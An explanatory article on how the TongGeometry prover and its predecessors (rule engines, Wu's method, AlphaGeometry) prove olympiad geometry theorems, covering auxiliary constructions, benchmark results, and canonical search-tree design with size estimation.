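# How TongGeometry's guided search solves olympiad geometry problems

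## Why olympiad geometry is hard for machines

TongGeometry is a computer program that proves plane geometry theorems at the level of school mathematics olympiads and composes new ones. It comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) described it in a December preprint, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*. The journal version (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) appeared under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, on 26 January 2026 according to China Daily (2026). The program combines a rule engine, which works out what follows from a diagram, with small language models, which choose extra points to draw.

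### What the problems ask for

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the yearly world contest for school students. Typically two of its six problems concern geometry, according to Trinh and Luong's *AlphaGeometry* (2024), which describes an earlier prover from Google DeepMind. A geometry problem describes a figure and states a claim about it, and the contestant has to write a proof.

Problem 4 of 2024, which TongGeometry solved, is a typical example. Take a triangle ABC in which AB is the shortest side and BC the longest. Let I be its incentre, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from inside. Draw two more tangents to that circle, one parallel to AC that meets BC at X, and one parallel to AB that meets BC at Y. Extend AI past I to meet the circle through A, B and C at P. Let K and L be the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to show that the angles KIL and YPX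 add up to 180°. The problem uses only terms from school geometry, but finding a proof is hard.

The strongest AI models can now solve olympiad problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 contest, and in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies achieved perfect scores that month. TongGeometry faces a different difficulty because it is a small program that must derive every line of its proof from a fixed list of rules.

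A computer can easily check the claim numerically. It picks coordinates for A, B and C, calculates the other points and measures the two angles. If the angles add up to 180.000000° for this triangle and for a thousand random others, the claim is almost certainly true. This doesn't prove the claim, because the computer has tried only finitely many triangles and measured each to finitely many decimals.

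A puzzle that Edward Langley posed in 1922 illustrates the gap. In a triangle ABC with angles of 80° at B and C, a line from C at 30° to CA meets AB at F, and a line from B at 20° to BA meets AC at E. The problem is to find the angle BEF. Computing it with trigonometry gives 30° to any chosen number of decimals, but cannot rule out a difference in later ones. In 1923, James Mercer proved that the angle is exactly 30° by drawing one more line, from B at 20° to BC. The rest of the proof uses a few isosceles triangles and the angle sum of a triangle.

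Zhang and colleagues call GeoGen, an earlier program that generates olympiad problems, a "theorem guesser" because it can confirm numerically that a fact holds in a diagram but cannot add the extra elements that a rigorous proof requires. A prover has to produce a chain of statements from the hypotheses to the claim, each following from earlier ones by a rule that holds in every diagram.

### Forward chaining and logical closure

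Each rule has the form "if certain facts hold, then another fact holds". *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) represents this as Q(x) ← P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x), where x stands for some points, and P₁, …, Pₖ and Q stand for relations such as "collinear" or "equal segments". Logicians call such a rule a definite Horn clause.

The simplest way to use these rules is forward chaining, in which a program starts from the given facts, applies every rule wherever its conditions hold, adds the results to the store, and repeats. The store and the rules together form a deductive database. *Four Geometry Problems to Introduce Automated Deduction in Secondary Schools* (2022) describes the cycle in much the same way, with the construction supplying the first facts and the program deriving more until it finds no new ones.

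Two rules are enough to watch it happen:

- Rule 1: a line perpendicular to one of two parallel lines is perpendicular to the other.
- Rule 2: two different lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel.

Suppose a program is given four lines p, q, r and s and three facts: p is parallel to q, q is perpendicular to r, and p is perpendicular to s. On the first pass, Rule 1 gives "p is perpendicular to r" and "q is perpendicular to s". Rule 2 does not apply yet, because no line has two known perpendiculars. On the second pass, r and s are both known to be perpendicular to p, so Rule 2 gives "r is parallel to s". On the third pass, neither rule gives a new fact, so the program stops with six facts, one for each pair of lines.

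That end point is the diagram's logical closure, from which the rules yield no further facts. If the claim is in the closure, the program can prove it by tracing it back through the facts that produced it. If the claim is missing, it may be false, or it may be true but need something for its proof that the rule list or the diagram lacks.

### Full angles

Forward chaining is awkward when a theorem has several cases, as school theorems about angles usually do. For example, when A, B, C and D lie on one circle, the angles ABC and ADC are equal if B and D are on the same side of the chord AC, and add up to 180° if they are on opposite sides. A program that uses angles as they are taught in school has to keep track of sides at every step, and a proof that is correct for one drawing can fail for another.

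Full angles remove most of this bookkeeping. The full angle ∠[u, v] is the anticlockwise rotation that makes line u parallel to line v, ignoring multiples of 180° because a half turn leaves a line's direction unchanged. *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) defines ∠[l, m] and ∠[u, v] as equal if the same rotation makes l parallel to u and m parallel to v.

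Suppose line u is at 20° to the horizontal and line v is at 70°. Then ∠[u, v] is 50°. Swapping the lines changes the sign, so ∠[v, u] is −50°, which is the same as 130° modulo 180°.

Suppose B and D lie on the circle on opposite sides of AC, with an angle of 50° at B and therefore 130° at D. If the turn from line AB to line CB is 50° anticlockwise, the turn from line AD to line CD is 130° clockwise, or −130°. Adding 180° gives 50°, so the two full angles are equal. The equation ∠[AD, CD] = ∠[AB, CB] covers both positions of D, and a rule engine can store it as one rule.

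The two toy rules also reduce to arithmetic. The full angle between parallel lines is 0° and between perpendicular lines is 90°, so Rule 1 becomes 0° + 90° = 90° and Rule 2 becomes 90° + 90° = 180° = 0°.

In the 2024 olympiad problem, the claim was that ∠KIL and ∠YPX add up to 180°. For full angles, 180° equals 0°, so ∠KIL = −∠YPX = ∠XPY, which is the equation TongGeometry proves. The translation loses a little information, because a full-angle equation cannot distinguish equal ordinary angles from ones that add up to 180°. The reader has to determine which is the case from the way the angles turn in the drawing.

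### Where the rules stop

A rule engine can get stuck trying to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which is Proposition 5 in the first book of Euclid's *Elements*.

The given fact is AB = AC, and the goal is to prove that the angle at B equals the angle at C. Suppose the engine has three rules: a midpoint lies on its segment and is equally far from both ends; two different triangles whose sides match in pairs are congruent; and congruent triangles have equal corresponding angles. The diagram has only three points, which form one triangle, so there is no second triangle to compare it to. No rule applies, and the closure contains only the given fact. The engine therefore can't prove the theorem, even though the theorem is true and the rules are sound.

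We add the midpoint M of BC and join it to A. The first rule gives MB = MC. Triangles ABM and ACM also have AB = AC, which was given, and share the side AM, so they are congruent by the second rule. By the third rule, angles ABM and ACM are equal, and these are the base angles because M lies on BC.

M appears in neither the hypothesis nor the claim. A point, line or circle that the proof needs but the problem does not mention is called an auxiliary construction. Trinh and colleagues use the same midpoint as their introductory example, and they treat such constructions as the geometric form of a problem found throughout theorem proving, where a proof depends on an object that is not in the statement. Rules like those above only relate objects already in the diagram, so applying them for longer will never add M.

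But whether a theorem needs an auxiliary construction depends on the rules. Pappus of Alexandria proved the same proposition without any new point, by comparing the triangle ABC with its own mirror image ACB. The sides match in pairs, so the triangle is congruent to its mirror image and the base angles are equal. An engine whose second rule did not require two different triangles would have found the congruence on its first pass and the equal angles on its second. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rediscovered this proof while working out by hand what a mechanical prover might do, and people later retold the story as if a program had found it. Better rules can therefore make some extra points unnecessary. Even so, people have often used them, as with Mercer's line and Euclid's own proof, which also adds lines to the figure.

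### Counting the choices

The point where the bisector of the angle at A meets BC works as well as M, given a rule that triangles are congruent when they agree in two sides and the angle between them.

Other choices are harder to judge. If the program adds the midpoint N of AB, the engine derives NA = NB but nothing that helps prove the base angles equal. If it then adds the midpoint T of AC, triangles ABT and ACN agree in two sides and the angle at A, so BT = CN. Triangles BNC and CTB then agree in all three sides, which again proves the base angles equal. Proclus gave a closely related proof in antiquity. A program that judged each point only by the facts derived immediately after adding it would discard N, which this proof needs, so the program has to look several steps ahead.

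Searching several steps ahead takes a lot of computation. If 100 drawing actions are available at each step and the proof needs four of them, there are 100 × 100 × 100 × 100, or 100 million, possible sequences, counting different orders separately. If the engine took one second to compute each closure, a single processor core would need a little over three years to try them all. In 90 minutes it would try 5,400 sequences, enough to cover all the one-action sequences and roughly half of the two-action sequences.

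Assuming a constant 100 choices per step also understates the difficulty, because each new point increases the number of possible actions. Suppose a diagram has six points and only two kinds of action are allowed: constructing the midpoint of two points, and constructing the centre of the circle through three. There are 15 pairs and 20 triples, so 35 choices. With seven points there are 56, with eight 84 and with nine 120. Four steps therefore give 35 × 56 × 84 × 120, or about 19.8 million sequences, about thirteen times as many as with a constant 35 choices. Real drawing languages have many more kinds of action, and an action such as "take any point on this line" has infinitely many outcomes unless the designer restricts it.

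The engine also slows down as points are added. Ten points in general position form 120 triangles and 7,140 pairs of triangles that might be congruent or similar. Fourteen points form 364 triangles and 66,066 pairs, which makes this part of the work about nine times larger.

The search is feasible only because few of these moves are any good. Ngô Bảo Châu, a Fields medallist whom Trinh and Luong quote, likens olympiad geometry to chess, with "a rather small number of sensible moves at every step". The difficulty is identifying the sensible moves, and before machine learning, programmers had to write the rules for doing so by hand.

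### What the language model contributes

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. If the text consists of geometry problems and solutions, with the auxiliary constructions written as short lines of code, the model can learn to predict the next construction for a new problem. It assigns each possible continuation a probability, which is used to rank the choices.

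The ranking does not have to be very good. If the model's top three suggestions include a useful action at each of four steps, the search has only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences to try instead of 100 million.

The rule engine computes the closure of the diagram. If the closure doesn't contain the claim, the model proposes something to draw, and the engine computes the closure of the enlarged diagram. The model never asserts that a fact is true, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot put a false step into the proof, provided that the rules are sound and the suggested point exists (parallel lines, for example, have no intersection). Trinh and Luong explain that the two parts make up for each other's weaknesses, since language models spot patterns quickly but often cannot reason rigorously, while rule engines are rigorous but can be slow and inflexible on large problems.

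TongGeometry's first solution to the 2024 olympiad problem contains one auxiliary construction, which extends AI beyond I to a point Z so that I is the midpoint of AZ. The engine then makes 33 numbered deductions, starting with a pair of congruent triangles and ending with ∠KIL = ∠XPY.

The engine guarantees its proofs only for the problem as entered, so an error in entering it can lead to a valid proof of a different theorem. Contest problems are written in ordinary language, often with conditions that deliberately hide the simplest way to draw the figure. Zhang and colleagues say that converting these problems into a program's own language still needs work.

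## Geometry provers from 1978 to January 2024

A prover can avoid auxiliary constructions by calculating with coordinates instead of applying geometric rules to the figure. The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a procedure for this in 1978. It leaves the coordinates as letters rather than numbers, so a single calculation covers every triangle and counts as a proof.

### Wu's method

The method turns each hypothesis into a polynomial that equals zero when the hypothesis holds, and does the same for the claim. It then tries to show that the claim's polynomial is zero whenever all the hypothesis polynomials are.

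A small theorem that Lynn uses in *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry* is enough to follow the steps. Suppose that the line from B to M, the midpoint of AC, meets AC at a right angle. Then AB = BC. Moving or turning a figure does not change its geometry, so A can sit at (0, 0) and C at (c, 0). Then M is at (m, 0) and B at (b, h), and the statements become:

- M is the midpoint of AC: 2m − c = 0
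- BM is perpendicular to AC: c(b − m) = 0
- Claim, AB² − BC² = 0: 2bc − c² = 0

The letters c and h are free, while the hypotheses fix m and b. The first hypothesis involves only m, and the second adds b. Mathematicians call this a triangular form, and it allows the method to remove the unknowns from the claim one at a time, starting with the last. Dividing the claim by the second hypothesis removes b:

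2bc − c² = 2 × c(b − m) + (2cm − c²)

The remainder is 2cm − c². Dividing it by the first hypothesis removes m:

2cm − c² = c × (2m − c) + 0

The final remainder is zero, so the claim's polynomial is a combination of two polynomials that both equal zero. This proves that AB = BC. Most problems don't start in triangular form, so the method must first divide the hypotheses by one another until each adds only one new unknown.

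The base-angle theorem, for which the rule engine in the earlier example needed an extra midpoint, requires no extra point here. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The hypothesis AB = AC becomes 2cx − c² = 0. The base angles have tangents y/x and y/(c − x), so the claim becomes y(c − 2x) = 0. Ordinary division would produce a fraction with c in the denominator, so the method multiplies the claim by c first:

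c × y(c − 2x) = −y × (2cx − c²)

The remainder is again zero, but this proves only that c times the claim is zero. The claim itself follows if c is not zero, that is, if B and C are different points. Wu's method collects such non-degeneracy conditions automatically. The slides *Geometric theorem proving* call a theorem that passes "generically true", meaning that it holds outside the degenerate cases.

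Trinh and colleagues note that the method can in theory decide any geometric statement made up of equalities, a guarantee that forward chaining lacks. It also works beyond plane geometry, including on solid figures. It does not handle inequalities, so it cannot express a condition such as "P lies between B and C".

In practice, the polynomials often grow too large. Each division can multiply the claim by a coefficient that is a long polynomial. Multiplying two 20-term polynomials gives up to 400 terms before like terms combine, and multiplying by a third gives up to 8,000. The resulting proof is a long identity that a person can hardly read, and it gives no geometric reason why the theorem is true.

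### The deductive database

Provers that work with geometric rules lack Wu's guarantee but produce readable proofs. In 2000, Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described the deductive database for geometry, which uses 75 rules. It is built on the forward chaining explained earlier, but searches for applicable rules more efficiently.

The deductive database takes each new fact and looks only for rules whose conditions that fact could complete. If the new fact is that q is perpendicular to s, for example, the program looks only for lines parallel to q or s and for other lines perpendicular to them. A simple program tests every rule against every combination of known facts on each pass, which repeats most of its work.

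This makes the closure faster to compute but adds nothing to it. Baeta and Quaresma (2023) point out in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* that the theorems the method can prove depend on the chosen rules, and that it is not a decision procedure, so it cannot settle every claim as true or false.

The database also cannot choose auxiliary points, so Chou and his co-authors wrote 18 templates for adding them. One applies when OA and OB are perpendicular and equally long, and extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. O is then the centre of a circle through A, B and C, which gives the engine a right angle at B. The template is no help in figures without this pattern. Trinh and colleagues argue that such templates can capture only the human experience that people are able to write down as fixed rules.

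### How AlphaGeometry made its training data

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024, replaced the templates with a language model. Trinh and colleagues trained the model on theorems and proofs they generated from random diagrams, because very few human solutions exist in a form that a program can read.

Their program built each diagram one object at a time, so that its conditions could not contradict one another, and the rule engine then computed the closure. For each fact in the closure, a traceback procedure found the premises and deductions it depended on, which gave a theorem and its proof.

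Obtaining examples of auxiliary constructions required a further step. For example, in a triangle ABC, a point H is placed so that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. BH meets AC at D, and CH meets AB at E. The engine derives that AH is perpendicular to BC, which is the theorem that a triangle's three altitudes meet at one point.

One proof uses two circles. The right angles at D and E put A, E, H and D on one circle and B, C, D and E on another. In full angles, the circles give ∠[AH, AC] = ∠[EC, ED] = ∠[BC, BH]. Adding ∠[AC, BC] to the first and last of these gives ∠[AH, BC] = ∠[AC, BH] = 90°.

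The proof needs D and E, but the theorem can be stated without them. The program therefore moves D and E from the premises to the proof, where they become auxiliary constructions. Trinh and colleagues use the term "dependency difference" for what the proof needs beyond the statement. The program also deletes subsets of these points and reruns the engine to discard any that the proof can do without.

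The process began with nearly a billion random diagrams and produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million were unique. About 9 million of these contained at least one auxiliary construction. Trinh and colleagues trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, on all 100 million unique examples and then further on those with constructions.

Random sampling produced few long proofs. Only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad test described below. The longest had 247 steps but only two auxiliary constructions. None of the test problems appeared in the synthetic data.

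### Adding algebra to the rules

Many steps in olympiad proofs consist of adding and subtracting known angles, which contestants call angle chasing. Covering every such sum with its own geometric rule would require a very long list of rules. AlphaGeometry's engine, DD+AR, joins the deductive database (DD) to a component for algebraic rules (AR).

AR represents each line by one unknown, its direction s measured from a fixed axis. The equality ∠ABC = ∠XYZ then becomes the linear equation s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). Taking logarithms makes equations between length ratios linear too, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

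The engine puts these equations into a matrix and applies Gaussian elimination, the standard method of removing unknowns by adding multiples of one equation to another. Trinh and colleagues give an example with three equations:

- a − b = b − c
- d − c = a − d
- b − c = c − e

Elimination turns them into a = 1.5d − 0.5e, b = d and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. If the letters stand for the logarithms of five segment lengths, the new equation b = d means that two of the segments are equally long. This follows because the first two original equations make both b and d the average of a and c. The engine finds such equalities in the same way when there are dozens of equations.

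DD and AR take turns. If DD derives that two lines are parallel, AR adds an equation setting their directions equal. AR then passes any new equalities back to DD, where they may supply a premise that a rule was missing. The exchange stops when neither finds anything new, usually after a few seconds and at most after a few minutes.

### The proof search

AlphaGeometry alternates between its engine, DD+AR, and a language model, starting with a run of the engine on the problem as stated. At each turn, the language model receives the problem and any earlier constructions as text and writes one more construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The loop ends when the engine proves the claim or after 16 rounds.

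AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, here 512. The search therefore does not depend on only the model's top-ranked construction at each round. In every round, the model writes 32 continuations for each partial solution, so a full beam produces 16,384 candidates.

The engine runs on the candidates as the model produces them, before the program decides which to keep. If none leads to a proof, the program ranks them by the language model's score, which reflects the probability the model assigns to the text, and keeps up to 512 of the highest-scoring candidates for the next round. At these settings, the first round has 32 candidates, the second has 1,024, and each of the other 14 has 16,384. A hard problem can therefore require about 230,000 runs of the engine, which Trinh and colleagues spread over a shared pool of 10,000 CPU workers.

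The ranking does not depend on what the engine has derived. When Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) retested AlphaGeometry in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, the paper that introduced the later solver HAGeo, they even ran the language model's entire beam search before running the engine on the resulting constructions. A construction that brings the diagram much closer to a proof without completing it ranks no higher for doing so, and the search drops it if the language model assigns it a low probability.

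### The IMO-AG-30 test

To compare provers, Trinh and colleagues collected IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards and translated them into a specialised geometry language. They set combinatorial geometry aside, and the language could express 75% of the remaining problems. It could not express geometric inequalities, for example. The resulting set of 30 problems is called IMO-AG-30.

The figures for human performance are estimates based on contest scores. The IMO awards up to seven points per problem, so a contestant with four points counted as having solved 0.57 of a problem, while a program got either 0 or 1. On this measure, contestants averaged 15.2 problems overall and gold medallists averaged 25.9, according to *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). The comparison is approximate, partly because contestants must understand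 the problem in ordinary language, while the programs receive it translated into a formal language.

The table combines these averages with the results Trinh and colleagues reported. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when they ran the tests. Gröbner bases are another algebraic method.

| Solver or group | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Full-angle method | 2 |
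| Gröbner bases | 4 |
| Deductive database (DD) | 7 |
| DD with hand-written templates | 9 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| DD+AR | 14 |
| DD+AR with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Average contestant | 15.2 |
| DD+AR with hand-written templates | 18 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

Adding algebraic reasoning (AR) to the deductive database (DD) doubled its score from 7 to 14. Adding the templates to DD+AR solved four more problems, and adding AlphaGeometry's language model instead solved eleven more. Trinh and colleagues ran the templates on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget.

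The model solved fewer problems, 21, when it was trained only on the 9 million examples with auxiliary constructions. Trinh and colleagues conclude that learning what the engine can derive by itself helps the model choose which points to add. This fits Pappus's proof, where a different rule made the extra point unnecessary.

AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with a beam of 8 instead of 512, and it solved the same number with the full beam but only two rounds. Most of the computation in the full search therefore went toward solving only four more problems.

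The traceback for Problem 1 of 2004 showed that AlphaGeometry's proof never used the premise that point O is the midpoint of BC, so AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem than the translated one. But the original problem also requires a point P to lie between B and C, and the general proof only shows that P is on the line BC.

### An invalid proof

Trinh and colleagues sent AlphaGeometry's solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems to the coach of the US olympiad team, who recommended full marks. Outside graders did not check most of the other proofs, and Duan and colleagues later found that the proof for Problem 1 of 2020 is wrong.

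The error is in step 9, which combines the known equalities ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE as if ∠ONM and ∠ONE were the same angle. They are the same only if M, N and E lie on one line, which the proof has not established. AlphaGeometry's correct score is therefore 24. Duan and colleagues suspect a mistake in the implementation, since a rule engine prevents false steps only if its code applies the rules correctly.

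### Combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry

In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues reported that Wu's method was much stronger on IMO-AG-30 than the earlier result suggested. They translated the problems by hand for Java Geometry Expert, a program that includes the method. They could not enter four of the 30 because the program lacked the necessary constructions. Wu's method solved 15 of the other 26.

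Trinh and colleagues had counted only ten solutions, although they allowed 48 hours per problem and also used an existing implementation. The difference may come from how the two teams entered the problems, but Sinha and colleagues do not establish the cause. On an ordinary laptop, 14 of the 15 solutions took less than five seconds and the other took three minutes. The laptop ran out of memory within five minutes on the remaining problems, so more time would probably not have helped.

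Wu's method and DD+AR also tend to fail on different problems. Sinha and colleagues ran them side by side and stopped when either found a proof. With five minutes per problem on the laptop, the pair solved 21 problems, seven more than DD+AR alone and within two of the silver average. Neither program used a language model or added auxiliary points.

Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, Problem 3 of 2021 and the second part of Problem 1 of 2008. Together the two systems solved 27 problems, more than the gold average of 25.9. Removing AlphaGeometry's invalid proof leaves at least 26, still above the average. By the time TongGeometry's preprint appeared in December 2024, passing the gold average on this test was no longer a first.

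## How TongGeometry turns diagrams into a finite tree

TongGeometry treats every diagram it could draw as a place on one large tree, with a blank canvas at the root. Zhang and colleagues describe this tree as finite. AlphaGeometry's data generator instead drew random diagrams and discarded repeats afterwards, which left only 100 million unique examples out of about 500 million. Zhang and colleagues argue that this generator gave no proper measure of the space of olympiad geometry and so left much of it unexplored.

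### States and actions

TongGeometry draws a diagram one action at a time. An action is a command with named inputs, such as taking the midpoint of two points or the incentre of a triangle. The command ExtendEqual(A, I) supplied the extra point Z in the olympiad proof described earlier. IntersectLineLine takes four points and marks where the line through the first two crosses the line through the other two.

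A state consists of the actions so far and every fact that the rule engine derives from the resulting diagram. For example, after the program draws a triangle ABC and the midpoint M of BC, the state includes that MB = MC and that B, M and C lie on one line. If the program then draws the midpoint L of AB, the new state also includes LA = LB. If the engine has a rule for lines joining midpoints, it can use the two midpoints together to derive that LM is parallel to AC, and the state includes that fact too.

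Each action adds objects to the drawing, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The resulting tree is finite as long as every state offers a finite number of actions and the program limits the length of each path.

The designer decides what counts as a single action. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, a later prover that builds on TongGeometry and packs some long ruler-and-compass constructions into single actions. One such action constructs the point where the two outer common tangents of two circles meet. This adds only one choice to the list, whereas constructing the point through several ordinary steps would multiply the choices at each step.

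### Saving a state and resuming from it

TongGeometry's drawing process is Markovian, meaning that what can happen next depends only on the present state. This is because the state contains everything required to list the possible actions and work out their results.

The program can save a state and continue from it later, so it doesn't have to redraw the diagram for each new action. Suppose a diagram took ten actions to draw and the program will try 100 different actions as the eleventh. If it started from a blank canvas each time, it would carry out 11 × 100 = 1,100 actions and update the facts after each one. Starting from the saved state, it needs only 100. The search for training problems uses saved states to return to promising diagrams.

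### Many routes to one diagram

Different action sequences can produce the same diagram. For example, a sequence can draw the incentre of triangle ABC before or after the triangle's circumcircle, the circle through A, B and C. Neither action uses the other's result, so both orders produce the same drawing and the same facts.

A program that treats the two results as different states stores the same diagram twice and can also explore every continuation of it twice. The number of routes rises quickly with the number of independent actions, from 6 possible orders for three actions to 3,628,800 for ten. Fewer orders are possible when some actions depend on others, since the program cannot use a point before drawing it.

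Because several routes can lead to the same diagram, the space is a network rather than a tree. A program can make it a tree by keeping one route to each diagram, called the diagram's canonical representation, and forbidding the reorderings. China Daily says TongGeometry uses a "normalized representation", which is another name for a canonical one.

A small scheme with three rules shows how such an ordering can work. Take a triangle ABC and four actions:

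- the midpoint K of AC
- the midpoint L of AB
- the incentre I of ABC
- the midpoint Q of AI

Q has to come after I, but the order is otherwise free, which leaves 12 possible sequences.

The first rule sorts the actions into stages. An action that uses only A, B and C belongs to stage 1, and any other action belongs one stage after its latest input. K, L and I are in stage 1, and Q is in stage 2 because it uses I. The program must finish each stage before it starts the next. This rules out sequences such as I, Q, K, L and leaves the six that end with Q.

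The second rule puts the actions within a stage in alphabetical order by type. "Incentre" comes before "midpoint", so I has to come first. This leaves only the orders I, K, L, Q and I, L, K, Q.

The third rule compares the inputs of actions of the same type. L is the midpoint of A and B, and K is the midpoint of A and C. AB comes before AC, so the only remaining sequence is I, L, K, Q. (For points that the program has added itself, it can compare the order in which it drew them.)

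The third rule also fixes how the program writes each action. For example, it always writes the midpoint of A and B, never the midpoint of B and A. Without this convention, there would be two ways to write each of the three midpoints and six ways to write the incentre, which gives 48 combinations. With the 12 possible orders, that makes 576 ways to describe one small diagram.

The program compares each proposed action with the last one and rejects it if it ranks earlier, so it does not have to generate all 576 routes and discard 575. After I, L and K, for example, it would reject the circumcircle of ABC, because "circumcircle" comes before "midpoint" in the alphabet. The ordering removes routes without losing any diagrams. The diagram that contains all four objects is still in the tree, on the branch that draws the circumcircle first.

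This check is also a reason to keep the action sequence in the state. If a state held only the finished drawing, it would not record which action came last. The permitted choices would then depend on information outside the state, so the process would no longer be Markovian.

### Pruning the remaining choices

A program can also prune actions that satisfy the ordering rules but are useless, such as constructing an object that cannot exist. Three points determine a circle only if they do not lie on one line, so once M is the midpoint of BC, the program can drop the circle through B, M and C from its list.

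Another case is an action that draws an existing object under a different name. If M is on BC, then BC, BM and CM are all names for the same line. Dropping a perpendicular from A to any of them gives the same foot, so the program needs only one of the three actions. A line with five known points has ten such names, so nine of the ten perpendiculars from A would be redundant.

Detecting these cases can require several steps of reasoning, because a diagram's description doesn't always reveal which points lie on one line. In TongGeometry's second solution to Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad, for example, Z is the point where the two extra tangents cross, one parallel to AC and the other to AB. The engine needs a chain of four deductions to establish that Z lies on the line AI, starting with a circle through I, Z and the points where the two tangents touch the incircle. Until then, the program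 can't treat AI and IZ as the same line. One advantage of storing the derived facts along with the drawing is that the program can detect such cases.

The same problem shows a kind of repetition that ordering cannot remove. The first solution draws Z by extending AI with ExtendEqual, and the second draws the same point with IntersectLineLine. The points are the same because a half turn about I takes line AC to the tangent parallel to it and line AB to the other tangent, so it takes A, where the lines cross, to the point where the tangents cross. Rules that only compare the order of actions would keep both solutions, because neither action is a reordering of the other.

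The two versions also give the engine different starting facts. ExtendEqual makes I the midpoint of AZ by definition, while in the second solution the engine has to prove this, which it does at step 27. The second proof takes 46 steps, compared with 33 for the first.

Ordering and pruning can save a lot of work even in a small search. *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs* (Knuth, 1975) uses a puzzle with four cubes whose faces have four colours. The player must line up the cubes so that each colour appears once along each of the four long sides of the row. Each cube can be turned 24 ways, so there are 24⁴ = 331,776 arrangements. Treating equivalent arrangements as one leaves 18,432. If the player also abandons an arrangement as soon as the cubes placed so far clash, only 524 cases remain to check.

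### Estimating the size of the tree

A tree of this kind soon becomes too large to count directly, but a program can estimate its size from random paths. It follows n paths from the root, choosing at random among the permitted actions. Along each path, it multiplies together the number of choices at every step, and then it averages the n products:

N ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ n

P₁ is the product for the first path, P₂ for the second, and so on. A path with c₁ choices at the first step, c₂ at the second, and so on up to cₘ at the last has the product c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, where m is the number of actions in each sequence the program counts.

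In 1975, Knuth published this method for predicting how long a search program would run. He had worked it out in 1962, and he recalls once waiting all night for a program that would have needed about a million centuries to finish.

A small tree shows why the average is right. Suppose the program can draw only the circumcircle, the incentre and one midpoint, in that order, but may skip any of them. It then has three possible two-action sequences: circumcircle and incentre, circumcircle and midpoint, and incentre and midpoint.

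A random path has three choices for its first action. If it starts with the circumcircle, two choices remain, so the product is 3 × 2 = 6. If it starts with the incentre, only the midpoint remains, so the product is 3 × 1 = 3. If it starts with the midpoint, no choices remain, so the product is 3 × 0 = 0. Each start is equally likely, so the average is (6 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3, which is the correct number of sequences.

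The same argument works for any tree. If a path has 3 choices and then 2, a random walk follows it with probability 1/6. The path contributes 6 to the total when the walk follows it, so its average contribution is 1. Adding these averages counts every path once. The argument holds only if the program chooses among the permitted actions with equal probability at each step.

The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. The diagram in TongGeometry's proof of the 2024 olympiad problem has ten points besides A, B, C and the auxiliary point Z. If the program drew each of them with one action and had exactly 100 choices every time, there would be 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible sequences.

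Such a number is a count of permitted action sequences. It is not the number of theorems, because the closure of a single diagram can contain many facts or none of any interest. It is also not exactly the number of different diagrams, because two different actions can draw the same point, as they did with Z.

### How uncertain such estimates are

Knuth's method gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from a single path can be far off. In the cube puzzle, where the correct number is 524, one path gives an estimate between 243 and 1,107. Errors can be much larger in a deep tree, because multiplication compounds small differences. If one path offers twice as many choices as another at each of 20 steps, its product is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as large. A few paths with unusually many choices can therefore dominate the average.

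Knuth himself warned about this with the example of an experiment that gives 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000,001 with probability 0.001. The true average is 1,001, but someone who ran the experiment a few times would almost certainly conclude that it was 1. Even 1,000 runs would miss the rare result about 37% of the time.

The method works especially poorly on lopsided trees. In *Estimating Search Tree Size* (2006), Kilby, Slaney and colleagues construct a family of trees that have only a few nodes on average, but for which the variance of Knuth's estimate can be infinite. They also tested how accurately the method detected the halfway point of a search. On 200 logic problems with no solution, the median estimate of the halfway point came after 49% of the search. On route-planning problems, it came after only 7%, because the method greatly underestimated how much of the tree was left.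 Kilby and colleagues suspect that the lopsided shape of those trees caused the error.

Canonical ordering tends to make a tree lopsided. In the example with three actions, the path that started with the circumcircle had two choices left and the path that started with the midpoint had none. In a real diagram, new points allow new actions, so paths rarely end that early, but the number of choices still depends on where the last action falls in the ordering. An estimate for a deep tree of this kind could easily be wrong by several powers of ten, and is more likely to be too low than too high, because a small sample may well miss the rare branches with the most choices.

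An error of that size would make little difference. Zhang and colleagues report that the search that produced TongGeometry's training data followed 143,379,886 unique paths. That is about one for every 700 billion of the 10²⁰ sequences in the example above. If there were a thousand times fewer sequences, the search would still have covered only about one in 700 million. Exhaustive search is infeasible either way, so the program needs a way to choose which branches to explore.

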